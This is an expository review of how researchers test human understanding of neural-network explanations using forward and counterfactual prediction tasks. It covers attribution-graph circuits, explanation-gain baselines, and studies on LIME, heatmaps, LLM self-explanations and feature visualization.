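# Testing human understanding of circuit explanations with prediction and simulation tasks

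## What a prediction test of understanding measures

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, adjusting them until the outputs are good. The people who build a network can therefore usually describe what it does without knowing how it does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how, by examining the network's internal parts. A prediction test is one way to find out whether such an explanation helps readers understand the network. Researchers give a person the explanation and then ask what the network will do in a case the person has not seen.

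The smallest part that a network itself defines is a unit, meaning a single neuron or channel. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that units are awkward to use in explanations because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that they can treat as one meaningful item, such as "mentions of Texas". The survey adds a causal condition, that activity in the feature should predict that the concept is present, and that changing this activity should change the behaviour associated with the concept. A feature label is a short description of what makes a feature or unit active, or of what it does to the output.

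A circuit explanation describes a behaviour in terms of internal parts and the causal links between them. An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for one prompt, with features as nodes and estimated causal effects as links. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal part, made to see what changes downstream.

### The Dallas example

In a simple example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model outputs "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training and skip the middle step.

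To find out, they drew an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. It begins with a replacement model, a version of the network in which features stand in for many of the original neurons. For a given prompt, each link between two features has a value equal to the source feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. If the values of the incoming links add up to more than a threshold, their sum is the target's activity. An algorithm then removes the nodes and links that contribute little to the output, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers sort related features into groups by hand, name the groups, and draw a much smaller diagram of how the groups affect one another. Readers normally see this smaller diagram, which Lindsey and colleagues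 describe as a distilled and subjective simplification.

In the Dallas diagram, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" promote a group labeled "say a capital", which pushes the model towards naming a capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote a group labeled "say Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

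They then intervened on the original network to check the diagram. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. The most informative intervention used features from a second prompt, which had Oakland in place of Dallas. They identified the features that represented California in that prompt, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features. The model output "Sacramento".

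More than one model has a circuit like this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, recovered a similar one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using groups of units instead of features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ran 100 prompts of the same pattern through the small model Gemma-2-2B, half about US states and half about countries. Their software found a group for the intermediate step for 97 of the 100 prompts.

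### From diagram to questions

All these results concern the network. They become a test of people once someone hides the outcome and asks a reader to predict it. The Dallas case yields three kinds of question:

- Forward simulation: the model receives the prompt about Dallas. Does it continue with "Austin" or "Houston"?
- Counterfactual simulation on the input: the reader has seen the Dallas case, and the prompt now names Oakland. Does the model continue with "Austin" or "Sacramento"?
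- Counterfactual simulation on an internal part: the prompt still names Dallas, but a researcher replaces the "Texas" features with "California" features. Does the model continue with "Austin" or "Sacramento"?

The correct answers are Austin, Sacramento and Sacramento. Only the last question depends much on how the network works. If the model had relied entirely on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing its "Texas" features would have made no difference, and "Austin" would have been the right prediction. The two options for that question therefore correspond to two rival accounts of the mechanism. The other two questions have the same answers under both accounts, and a reader can answer them just by knowing the state capitals.

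### Two meanings of simulatability

Researchers often call the property that such questions test "simulatability", but they have used the word in two senses. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) meant that a person can take in the whole model and, given the input and the model's parameters, work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton conceded that what counts as reasonable is subjective. He also concluded, against common opinion, that simple kinds of model are not automatically transparent, because a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network.

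Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked for something weaker and easier to measure. They objected that researchers judged interpretability largely by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments with people instead. In their forward simulation task, people receive an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". If a model completes the Dallas prompt with "Houston", then "Houston" is the correct answer in the test, even though it is factually wrong.

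Unlike the version above, their counterfactual simulation task asked people what would have to change for the model to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned this into a prediction task, partly because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than edits that people have to invent. The person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. Later studies of language models have kept this format.

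Nobody can simulate a large language model in Lipton's sense. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku alone has 30 million features. Tests of circuit explanations therefore rely on the predictive sense, but a person can predict an output correctly while understanding nothing about the model. Most of the effort in designing these tests goes into ruling that out.

### Scoring

The simplest format is a forced choice, in which the person must pick one of two possible outputs. (In the "binary forced choice" of Doshi-Velez and Kim, people instead see two explanations and pick the better one.) Hase and Bansal required an answer on every item because people could otherwise answer only where an explanation applied and skip the rest, so an explanation that covers only a few special cases would score too well.

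The chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would produce, 50% with two options and 25% with four. It is a fair baseline only if the correct answers are evenly spread over the options. Circuit interventions can easily make the answers uneven. When Arora and colleagues switched off groups of units in the capitals circuit one at a time, most groups had little effect on the model's top outputs. A person who always answered "no change" would do very well on a test that drew its questions at random from those interventions. Hase and Bansal avoided this imbalance by choosing altered inputs so that the model's prediction stayed the same exactly half the time.

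Even on a balanced test, people do not guess at random. They bring general knowledge and hunches about how computers behave. The useful comparison is therefore with the baseline without explanation, which is the accuracy of people who do the same task and see no explanation. Subtracting it gives the explanation gain:

explanation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Barez and colleagues call the same quantity "explanation utility" and recommend it as a standard measure for the field. In this sense, predictive understanding is how well a person predicts new cases compared with that baseline.

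Researchers can obtain the baseline from a separate group, or from the same people before they see any explanation. Hase and Bansal tested the same people twice on the same items, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows their two-phase design. Testing the same people twice removes differences in ability between groups, but people may also improve through practice. Separate groups avoid the practice effect but require more participants. Neither design shows that the content of the explanation caused the improvement, since people may try harder when they have a diagram in front of them. A sham explanation, which looks real but carries no true information, can control for this. For the Dallas prompt, it might be the same diagram with its labels shuffled.

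Felt understanding is a separate measurement of how well people say they understand, either in an overall rating or as a stated confidence in each answer. An invented example shows why a study should measure both felt understanding and prediction accuracy. Suppose one group answers two-option questions about a language model without a diagram, and a comparable group answers the same questions with a diagram. After each answer, people estimate how likely they are to be right.

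| Invented figures | Without diagram | With diagram | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| Mean confidence | 62% | 85% | +23 points |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 2 points | 17 points | +15 points |

The explanation gain is 8 points, so the diagram helped, but confidence rose by 23 points. Without the diagram, people estimated their error rate fairly accurately. With it, they expected to be wrong on 15% of the questions but were wrong on 32%. Psychologists call a related tendency the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a mechanism better than they do. Detecting the overconfidence in this study required both predictions and confidence ratings. Ratings alone would have suggested that the diagram was a large success.

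Whether an 8-point gain could be luck also depends on the amount of data. If each group gave 100 independent answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so a gain of 8 could easily be luck. With 1,000 answers per group, the standard error would be about 2 points. Real answers are not independent, because each person gives many of them and some questions are harder than others. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both people and questions when they computed their margins of error.

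### Leaked answers and common sense

An explanation can give away the answer. The Dallas diagram ends in a group labelled "say Austin", so anyone who can see it can read off the answer to the forward simulation question. Accuracy would approach 100% and the explanation gain would be large, but the score would measure only the ability to read a label. Older kinds of explanation have the same problem. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, typically displays the model's predicted probability along with the weights. Hase and Bansal counted three earlier studies that used the same items for the explanations and the test.

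To address this, they tested people on different inputs from the ones explained. In their forward test, people studied explanations of some inputs and then predicted the outputs for others. In the counterfactual test, people saw an explanation of the original input and answered a question about an altered version. This separation is harder with attribution graphs, because each graph covers a single prompt and a reader may need several to see any pattern. Patel and colleagues cite one to two researcher-hours for annotating one graph fully by hand. Their automated version costs between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph, which makes a set of practice diagrams affordable.

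The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. A person who reads that researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" can guess "Sacramento" without seeing a diagram. If both groups read the same description of the intervention, the hint also raises the baseline, so it does not inflate the gain.

The other common fault, which overlaps with that case, is asking questions that people can answer from common sense. Most people who know the capital of Texas will predict "Austin" for the Dallas prompt, and their accuracy looks like evidence of understanding if the test has no baseline. Adding a baseline can make the test underrate the explanation instead. If people already score 95% unaided, even an excellent explanation can add at most 5 points, so it will look useless.

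One solution is to include many cases in which the model is wrong. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was right on only half of them, which means a person who always predicts the true answer scores 50%. A test on the capitals task could do the same, since Gemma-2-2B fails on some of the 100 prompts that Patel and colleagues assembled.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instead tells annotators to set aside their own knowledge and judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically entails an answer to the new question. If it doesn't, the case counts as unsimulatable and is left out of the accuracy score. The paper adopted this rule after annotators disagreed about cases such as "Can turtles outlive sharks?". Some thought that an explanation about comparing lifespans settled the question, while others objected that it never mentioned the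 lifespan of either animal. The rule makes the task clearer, but without forced answers, an explanation that settles very little can still score well on the few cases it does settle.

A third possibility is to ask about interventions whose results are hard to guess. Arora and colleagues published several interventions for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which by default gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top output, at 93.4%. A reader could predict this from the diagram, since the state remains once the push towards a capital is gone. The effect of switching off the group "Dallas Texas" is harder to predict. "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%, but "Austin" was still the top output. A reader who took the diagram for a single chain in which every link is necessary would have predicted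 otherwise. Questions like this can identify readers who know the steps in an explanation but not how much each step contributes to the output.

An explanation can also supply general knowledge that helps with prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model take the prediction test in place of a person, as a model simulator. The test used questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing one Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy on that model's other answers by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy on different models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Much of the gain therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict the answers of any competent reader. A circuit diagram can have the same effect. Someone who has never heard of Dallas can learn from the diagram that it is in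 Texas and that the state's capital is Austin, and then predict how almost any good language model will complete the prompt.

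## Predicting outputs from simple models, highlighted inputs and written reasons, 2016 to 2026

A reader of a circuit diagram has to carry a result through several steps. Researchers have measured this ability with models small enough to run by hand. In those studies the explanation is the complete model, so a wrong prediction comes from the reader or from how the researchers laid the model out. Other studies have tested explanations that leave out most of a larger model's calculation.

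### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed answers from the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The decision tree was drawn as a flow chart of yes/no questions. The logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and converts the total into a yes or no. Each node in the neural network does a similar sum and passes the result on. For the regression and the network, people filled in a worksheet with a blank for every intermediate result.

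The inputs were meaningless numbers labelled a, b, c and so on, so people could not use outside knowledge. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so chance (50%) is a reasonable substitute here for a baseline without explanation. After working out one output, people saw the same input with one number changed and gave the new output. They could look at their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

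| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time. The 54% for the changed input to the neural network was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This network was far simpler than any language model, and people could see every weight.

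Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model on a given input, including comparisons, sums and memory lookups. In an example tree, one input took 17 operations and another, whose answer was further down the tree, took 32. People took longer when the count was higher, but their accuracy clearly fell with the count only for decision trees. The regressions and networks each covered a narrower range of counts, and their ranges did not overlap, so the study cannot separate the effect of a calculation's length from that of its type. Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but the only models of that size in the study were neural networks.

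The chance of making a mistake grows with the length of a calculation. Someone who gets each operation right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 17 operations without a mistake 84% of the time, 32 operations 72% of the time and 100 operations 37% of the time. Accuracy on yes/no questions should fall more slowly, because a small mistake often leaves the final answer unchanged.

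Longer explanations do not always make people less accurate. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied sets of if-then rules. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not pause for too long. The rules described which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien, depending on observations such as the weather and the alien's mood. People used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check whether a given one was correct, or to say whether changing one observation would change that answer.

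The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could vary one property at a time. Lengthening the rules from 2 lines to 5 or 10 added about one second per extra line to the time people needed to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept (a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules) added about six seconds. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, though people rated longer rule sets as harder to use. People were less accurate when answering counterfactual questions than when choosing a recommendation.

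The instructions and screening probably explain part of the contrast with Slack and colleagues. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed at practice. The structure of the task probably matters too. Someone reading a list of rules can skip to the line that applies, but in a worksheet every result feeds into the next, so an early mistake carries through. A circuit diagram is more like the worksheet in this respect.

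With the rule sets, people also took roughly 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring combination of conditions had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Group names in an attribution graph, such as "say a capital", may slow readers in a similar way. Readers would struggle without these names, since the underlying features are much harder to read than a list of conditions. But each name is something extra to learn, so a diagram with fewer nodes is not necessarily quicker to use.

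### Transparent models with few or many inputs

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared people who could see a model's workings with people who could not, which neither of those studies did. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York City with the help of a model that had either two inputs or eight. In each group, some people could see the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

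Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the researchers chose cases in which the two models gave the same prediction after rounding. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants studied ten apartments along with the model's predictions and the real prices, then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. The groups that could not see the weights learned only from the examples, so they provide a baseline without explanation.

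People who could see the two weights of the simpler model made the smallest errors. People who could see all eight weights of the larger model made the largest errors of the four groups, larger even than those of people who saw no weights. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same pattern. The researchers had predicted the advantage of the visible two-input model. They noticed the harm from showing eight weights only afterwards, so the evidence for it is weaker, although it appeared in both experiments. One of the eight weights was also odd, since it lowered the predicted price for additional rooms.

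The researchers then tested whether people would notice a mistake. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million because it weighted bathrooms so heavily. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. This is surprising, because they could have seen the cause of the mistake in the weights.

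In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, which used only the two-input model, but disappeared again when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the display of weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. The message's effect fits that explanation, but the message also told people to consider the unusual layout, so they may have lowered their estimates for other reasons. Showing people the two weights made them better at predicting the model and worse at correcting it, so a high prediction score may not be useful in itself.

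Confidence in a model was also a poor guide to how closely people followed its predictions. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-input model were more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own price estimates were no closer to the model's. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

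### Explanations of single predictions

With larger networks, researchers usually explain one output at a time. Hase and Bansal tested five such methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 answers. One of the models they explained classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. The other used a person's details to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The methods were:

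- LIME, which lists the five words or details with the largest estimated weights.
- Anchor, which gives a short rule that almost guarantees the same prediction whenever its conditions hold.
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of small edits that would change the prediction.
- Prototype, which shows the most similar case from a set that the model uses for comparison.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

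In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting, and some complained of trouble remembering what they had learned. A low score could therefore reflect poor memory as well as a poor explanation.

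Before people saw any explanations, their average accuracy over both kinds of test was 62.7% on the reviews and 70.7% on the incomes. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the incomes (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20) but by only 1.0 point on the reviews. Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points on counterfactual questions (interval about 1 to 18) and did not help in the forward test. No other method had an effect distinguishable from zero. The researchers made 20 comparisons by grouping the same answers in two ways, and about one of these would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the two positive results are at best suggestive. The intervals are also wide enough that several of the other methods could have had real but moderate effects.

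People also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating for both models, although it clearly helped with only one. Composite explanations were also among the best rated, but they raised accuracy on the incomes by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal then checked whether people were more likely to answer a counterfactual question correctly when they had rated its explanation higher. Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points for the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for the incomes. The data do not rule out a useful relationship, since a gain of 5 points per step would be large across the whole scale, but they give no reason to replace a prediction test with ratings.

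In one of the questions that people found hard, the model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's prediction changed to negative. After seeing explanations, people gave only 7 correct answers out of 13. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive prediction, but the rule did not cover sentences without that word. Circuit diagrams raise the same difficulty, as when "Austin" remained the top output without the "Dallas Texas" group.

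Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that Hase and Bansal's design might have a practice effect, and assigned a separate group to each condition. They collected data from 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the screening, and tested six kinds of heatmap, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output.

Participants saw five images with the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted the output for seven new images without any heatmaps. They did this three times, and could look back at the training images during the test. One group received a sham explanation, a map of the visually striking parts of each image that the researchers had computed without using the model at all. There were three tasks:

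- Huskies and wolves. The model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The creators of LIME had used a similar task in 2016, but they asked people whether they trusted the model and did not ask them to predict it.
- Leaves from two plant families that people could not easily tell apart by shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, from the large image collection ImageNet. The researchers chose this pair because the model often confused them.

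The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for four of the groups. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are two of the heatmap methods.

| Task | No heatmap | Sham heatmap | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% | 74% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 54% | 56% |

Grad-CAM had an explanation gain of about 21 points on the huskies and wolves, the largest in any of these studies of single predictions. The sham heatmaps produced no similar gain, so extra effort does not explain it. On the leaves, SmoothGrad and two other methods gave smaller but statistically significant gains, while Grad-CAM's gain was not significant. No method helped with the foxes.

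Researchers often judge a heatmap by removing the pixels it marks as most important and measuring how far the model's score drops. A large drop suggests that the heatmap is faithful to the model. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps scoring well on this measure were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. The similarity of the highlighted regions between classes was a better predictor of usefulness. Heatmaps helped less when these regions looked much the same in both classes, as they did for the foxes.

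This makes sense if a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. Someone who learns that the ears matter still does not know whether the model responds to pointed ears or to large ones. This account rests on a correlation across three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could be responsible. But it suggests a reason to expect more from feature labels, which are supposed to name what the model detects.

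### Written reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words. These self-explanations are easy to read, but a convincing one may have little to do with how the model produced its answer. An early test, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

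People read explanations like this and inferred the model's answers to related yes/no questions. When they judged that an explanation determined the answer, they were correct about 80% of the time. The study had no baseline without explanations, so this figure does not show how much the explanations helped. The explanations clearly had some influence, because accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers had the models generate explanations for the answer they had not chosen. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how accurately people inferred the model's answers from it. On another dataset, about which of two replies people would prefer, the reported accuracy of 85% to 93% came from GPT-4 predicting the model's answers, not from people.

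*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added the missing baseline of predictions made without an explanation in January 2026. Its 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. They guessed GPT-4's answer to the altered version and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

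Each accuracy figure covers 700 questions. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. The study presents the result as evidence that explanations help people, but its human data are also compatible with no benefit. The rise in confidence is much harder to attribute to chance. Volunteers felt considerably surer of their predictions after reading the explanations, even though the explanations improved those predictions little, if at all.

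Accuracy differed widely between the types of question behind these averages. With explanations, it rose from 76% to 82% when the altered question added a background fact, and from 36% to 40% when the alteration reversed an assumption in the original question. Guessing would have given 50%. The volunteers' written comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and became unsure when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not covered. Some also changed a correct answer to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer.

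Two language models, acting as judges, took the same kind of test and appeared to benefit much more than the volunteers. Across explanations from three models, the weaker judge gained about 31 points on average and the stronger judge about 15. The comparison is inexact because the volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations and had to guess every time, whereas the judges could decline to answer. Even on the questions that both answered, a judge's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and random yes/no answers would match about half the time. A large gain for a judge is therefore weak evidence of a gain for people.

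The same caution applies to the other 2026 study, Hong and Roth's test on Wikipedia passages, which used GPT-5-mini in place of people. They compared several kinds of explanation using 1,204 pairs of questions and three small language models. For some explanations, they used a method that finds the parts of a passage with the most influence on an answer, then either inserted those parts into a fixed sentence or had another language model reword them. Other explanations were the models' own reasons, written either step by step before the answer or as a short justification after it. The table shows how many points each kind added to GPT-5-mini's rate of exactly correct predictions.

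| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Influential parts, reworded | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

Single words were nearly useless, probably because they carried too little context. Rewording made the explanations more fluent but removed most of the benefit of quoting a whole sentence. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, largely by supplying information about the passage. In the January study, however, judges gained about as much from justifications written after the answer as from step-by-step reasoning. The ranking of explanations therefore seems to depend on the task. Hong and Roth do not settle how closely a judge's gains match what people would learn from the same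 text.

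## Predicting how single units in vision networks respond, 2020 to 2024

A circuit explanation covers parts in the middle of a network as well as its output. Someone who reads that a "dog head" unit feeds a "dog" unit can use this only if they know which images activate the "dog head" unit. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers working on image classifiers directly tested whether people could predict which images activate a given unit. Their experiments are the largest body of human tests on the parts of circuits.

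Most of the networks were convolutional, and a unit in such a network is a channel. A channel applies one small pattern detector at every position in an image. The researchers averaged its responses over all positions to get a single number for the unit's activity on that image.

### Synthetic and real images as explanations

Researchers usually explain a unit in a vision network with a set of images. Feature visualization synthesizes these images. A program starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activity, and changes all the pixels slightly to increase that activity. It repeats the calculation and the changes many times. Without constraints, the result is usually noise that people cannot interpret, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural-looking images. Most of the experiments used a version of this method that Chris Olah and colleagues published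 in 2017.

The simpler alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and show the ones that activate the unit most. Supporters of feature visualization had reason to expect these photographs to be less informative than synthetic images. Feathers usually appear with beaks, claws and blue sky, so a set of bird photographs may not show which of these the unit detects. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the unit's activity. Critics replied that the constraints on synthetic images might produce attractive pictures that misrepresent the unit.

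### Choosing the more active image

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of explanation in a forward simulation task. On each trial, a person saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it as little as possible. The reference images were either all synthetic or all real. The person had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, activated the unit strongly. The units came from Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

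The first experiment had ten participants. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance (50%). It rose to 82% with synthetic images and 92% with real ones, for explanation gains of roughly 30 and 40 points. Both gains exceed the 21-point gain from Grad-CAM heatmaps with huskies and wolves. With real images, participants also answered faster and were more confident in their correct answers.

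A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the presentation, and real images gave higher accuracy than synthetic ones in every version. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% if the image was synthetic and 73% if it was real. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for real ones. The 72% was 10 points lower than in the first experiment, which used the same number of images, so the usefulness of synthetic images is harder to estimate.

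People who knew convolutional networks did about as well as people who did not, with no significant difference between them. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published examples of feature visualization are unusually clear, by comparing randomly chosen units with units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher for the picked units. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference.

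Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and the average rating was neutral. Some found the images exhausting to interpret, and four said their first instinct was more reliable than careful thought. The researchers were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not tell how they had done it. Participants may have been matching the overall look of the images without forming any idea of what the unit detects.

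Borowski and colleagues responded to the objection that real reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are also real. They argued that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it responds to ordinary inputs. They added that supporters of feature visualization had presented the fact that it did not depend on natural images as a strength, because this was supposed to isolate the relevant pattern more precisely.

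### More networks and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to test whether units are easier to understand in larger and newer networks. They chose 767 units at random from nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

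With real reference images, participants were about 80% accurate for every network. Accuracy was slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, and training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million made no clear difference. Synthetic images helped less than real ones in every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers had no group without reference images and used chance as the baseline, which is reasonable given the near-chance scores in the earlier experiment.

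An accuracy of 80% is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because the questions were about as easy as the researchers could make them. For each unit, they ranked the more than one million images in ImageNet's training set by how strongly each activated the unit. They set aside the top 180 as possible reference images and drew the correct answers from the next 20. Every correct answer was therefore in about the top 0.02% of images, while the wrong answer came from the opposite end of the ranking.

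They then repeated the experiment on two networks, a ResNet-50 with standard training and another that had learned from images paired with captions. The reference images still came from the extremes, but the test images were more ordinary:

| Difficulty | Source of the test images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The extremes | About 80% correct with real reference images |
| Medium | 99th percentile | Sharp fall with real images; close to chance with synthetic ones |
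| Hard | 95th percentile | Further fall with real images; synthetic ones not tested |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | Further fall with real images; synthetic ones not tested |

An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but in a collection of a million, about 10,000 images activate it more strongly. Most people could tell when the pattern that most activates a unit was present in its clearest form, but they had much more trouble when it was somewhat weaker. Results on the easy questions, which showed the clearest form, therefore overstated how well people understood the unit's behaviour on ordinary images.

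This matters for circuits because an ordinary photograph rarely drives a given unit to its extreme. A reader following a circuit usually needs to know how active a unit will be in the middle of its range, which even the "very hard" questions did not test. Choosing units that did well on the easy questions would not have avoided the problem, because those scores poorly predicted how far accuracy would fall on harder ones.

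The harder questions would be unfair if a unit detected one thing at its extreme and something else at lower levels of activity, because the reference images would then explain the wrong behaviour. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for signs of this in the distribution of each unit's activity, where strong responses with a separate cause might form a separate peak. They found a single peak with a smooth tail and concluded that the easy and hard images probably involved the same behaviour. This is only indirect evidence, because a unit that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to carpets could also have a smooth distribution. If units do behave this way, the low scores are due to a fault in the explanation rather than the test, since a reader who sees only extreme images learns nothing about the carpets.

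### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Forward simulation does not test the main argument for feature visualization, which is that it separates the pattern that causes a unit's activity from things that merely appear alongside it. A reader who confuses feathers with birds can still do well if every test image with feathers shows a whole bird. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention on the image. They prepared each question about an Inception V1 unit as follows:

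1. They chose a photograph that strongly activated the unit.
2. They found the position at which a square patch of 90 by 90 pixels would reduce the unit's activity most. The patch was a single colour, the average of the pixels it covered.
3. They found the position at which the same patch would leave the activity as high as possible.
4. They showed people both altered copies, usually with nine reference images, and asked which copy activated the unit more.

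If the unit detects dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is still visible. Both copies come from the same photograph, so people need to know which part of it the unit responds to and cannot succeed just by picking the copy that looks more like the reference images overall.

The researchers recruited 323 people online and also answered the questions themselves. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference image:

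- synthetic images from feature visualization
- real photographs that strongly activated the unit
- a mixture of five real and four synthetic images
- real photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no reference images

People were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% to 68% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with each of the alternatives. Every kind of explanation improved accuracy compared with having none, but the differences between kinds were not significant. The results showed neither the supposed causal advantage of synthetic images nor the 10-point advantage that real images had in the first forward simulation experiment.

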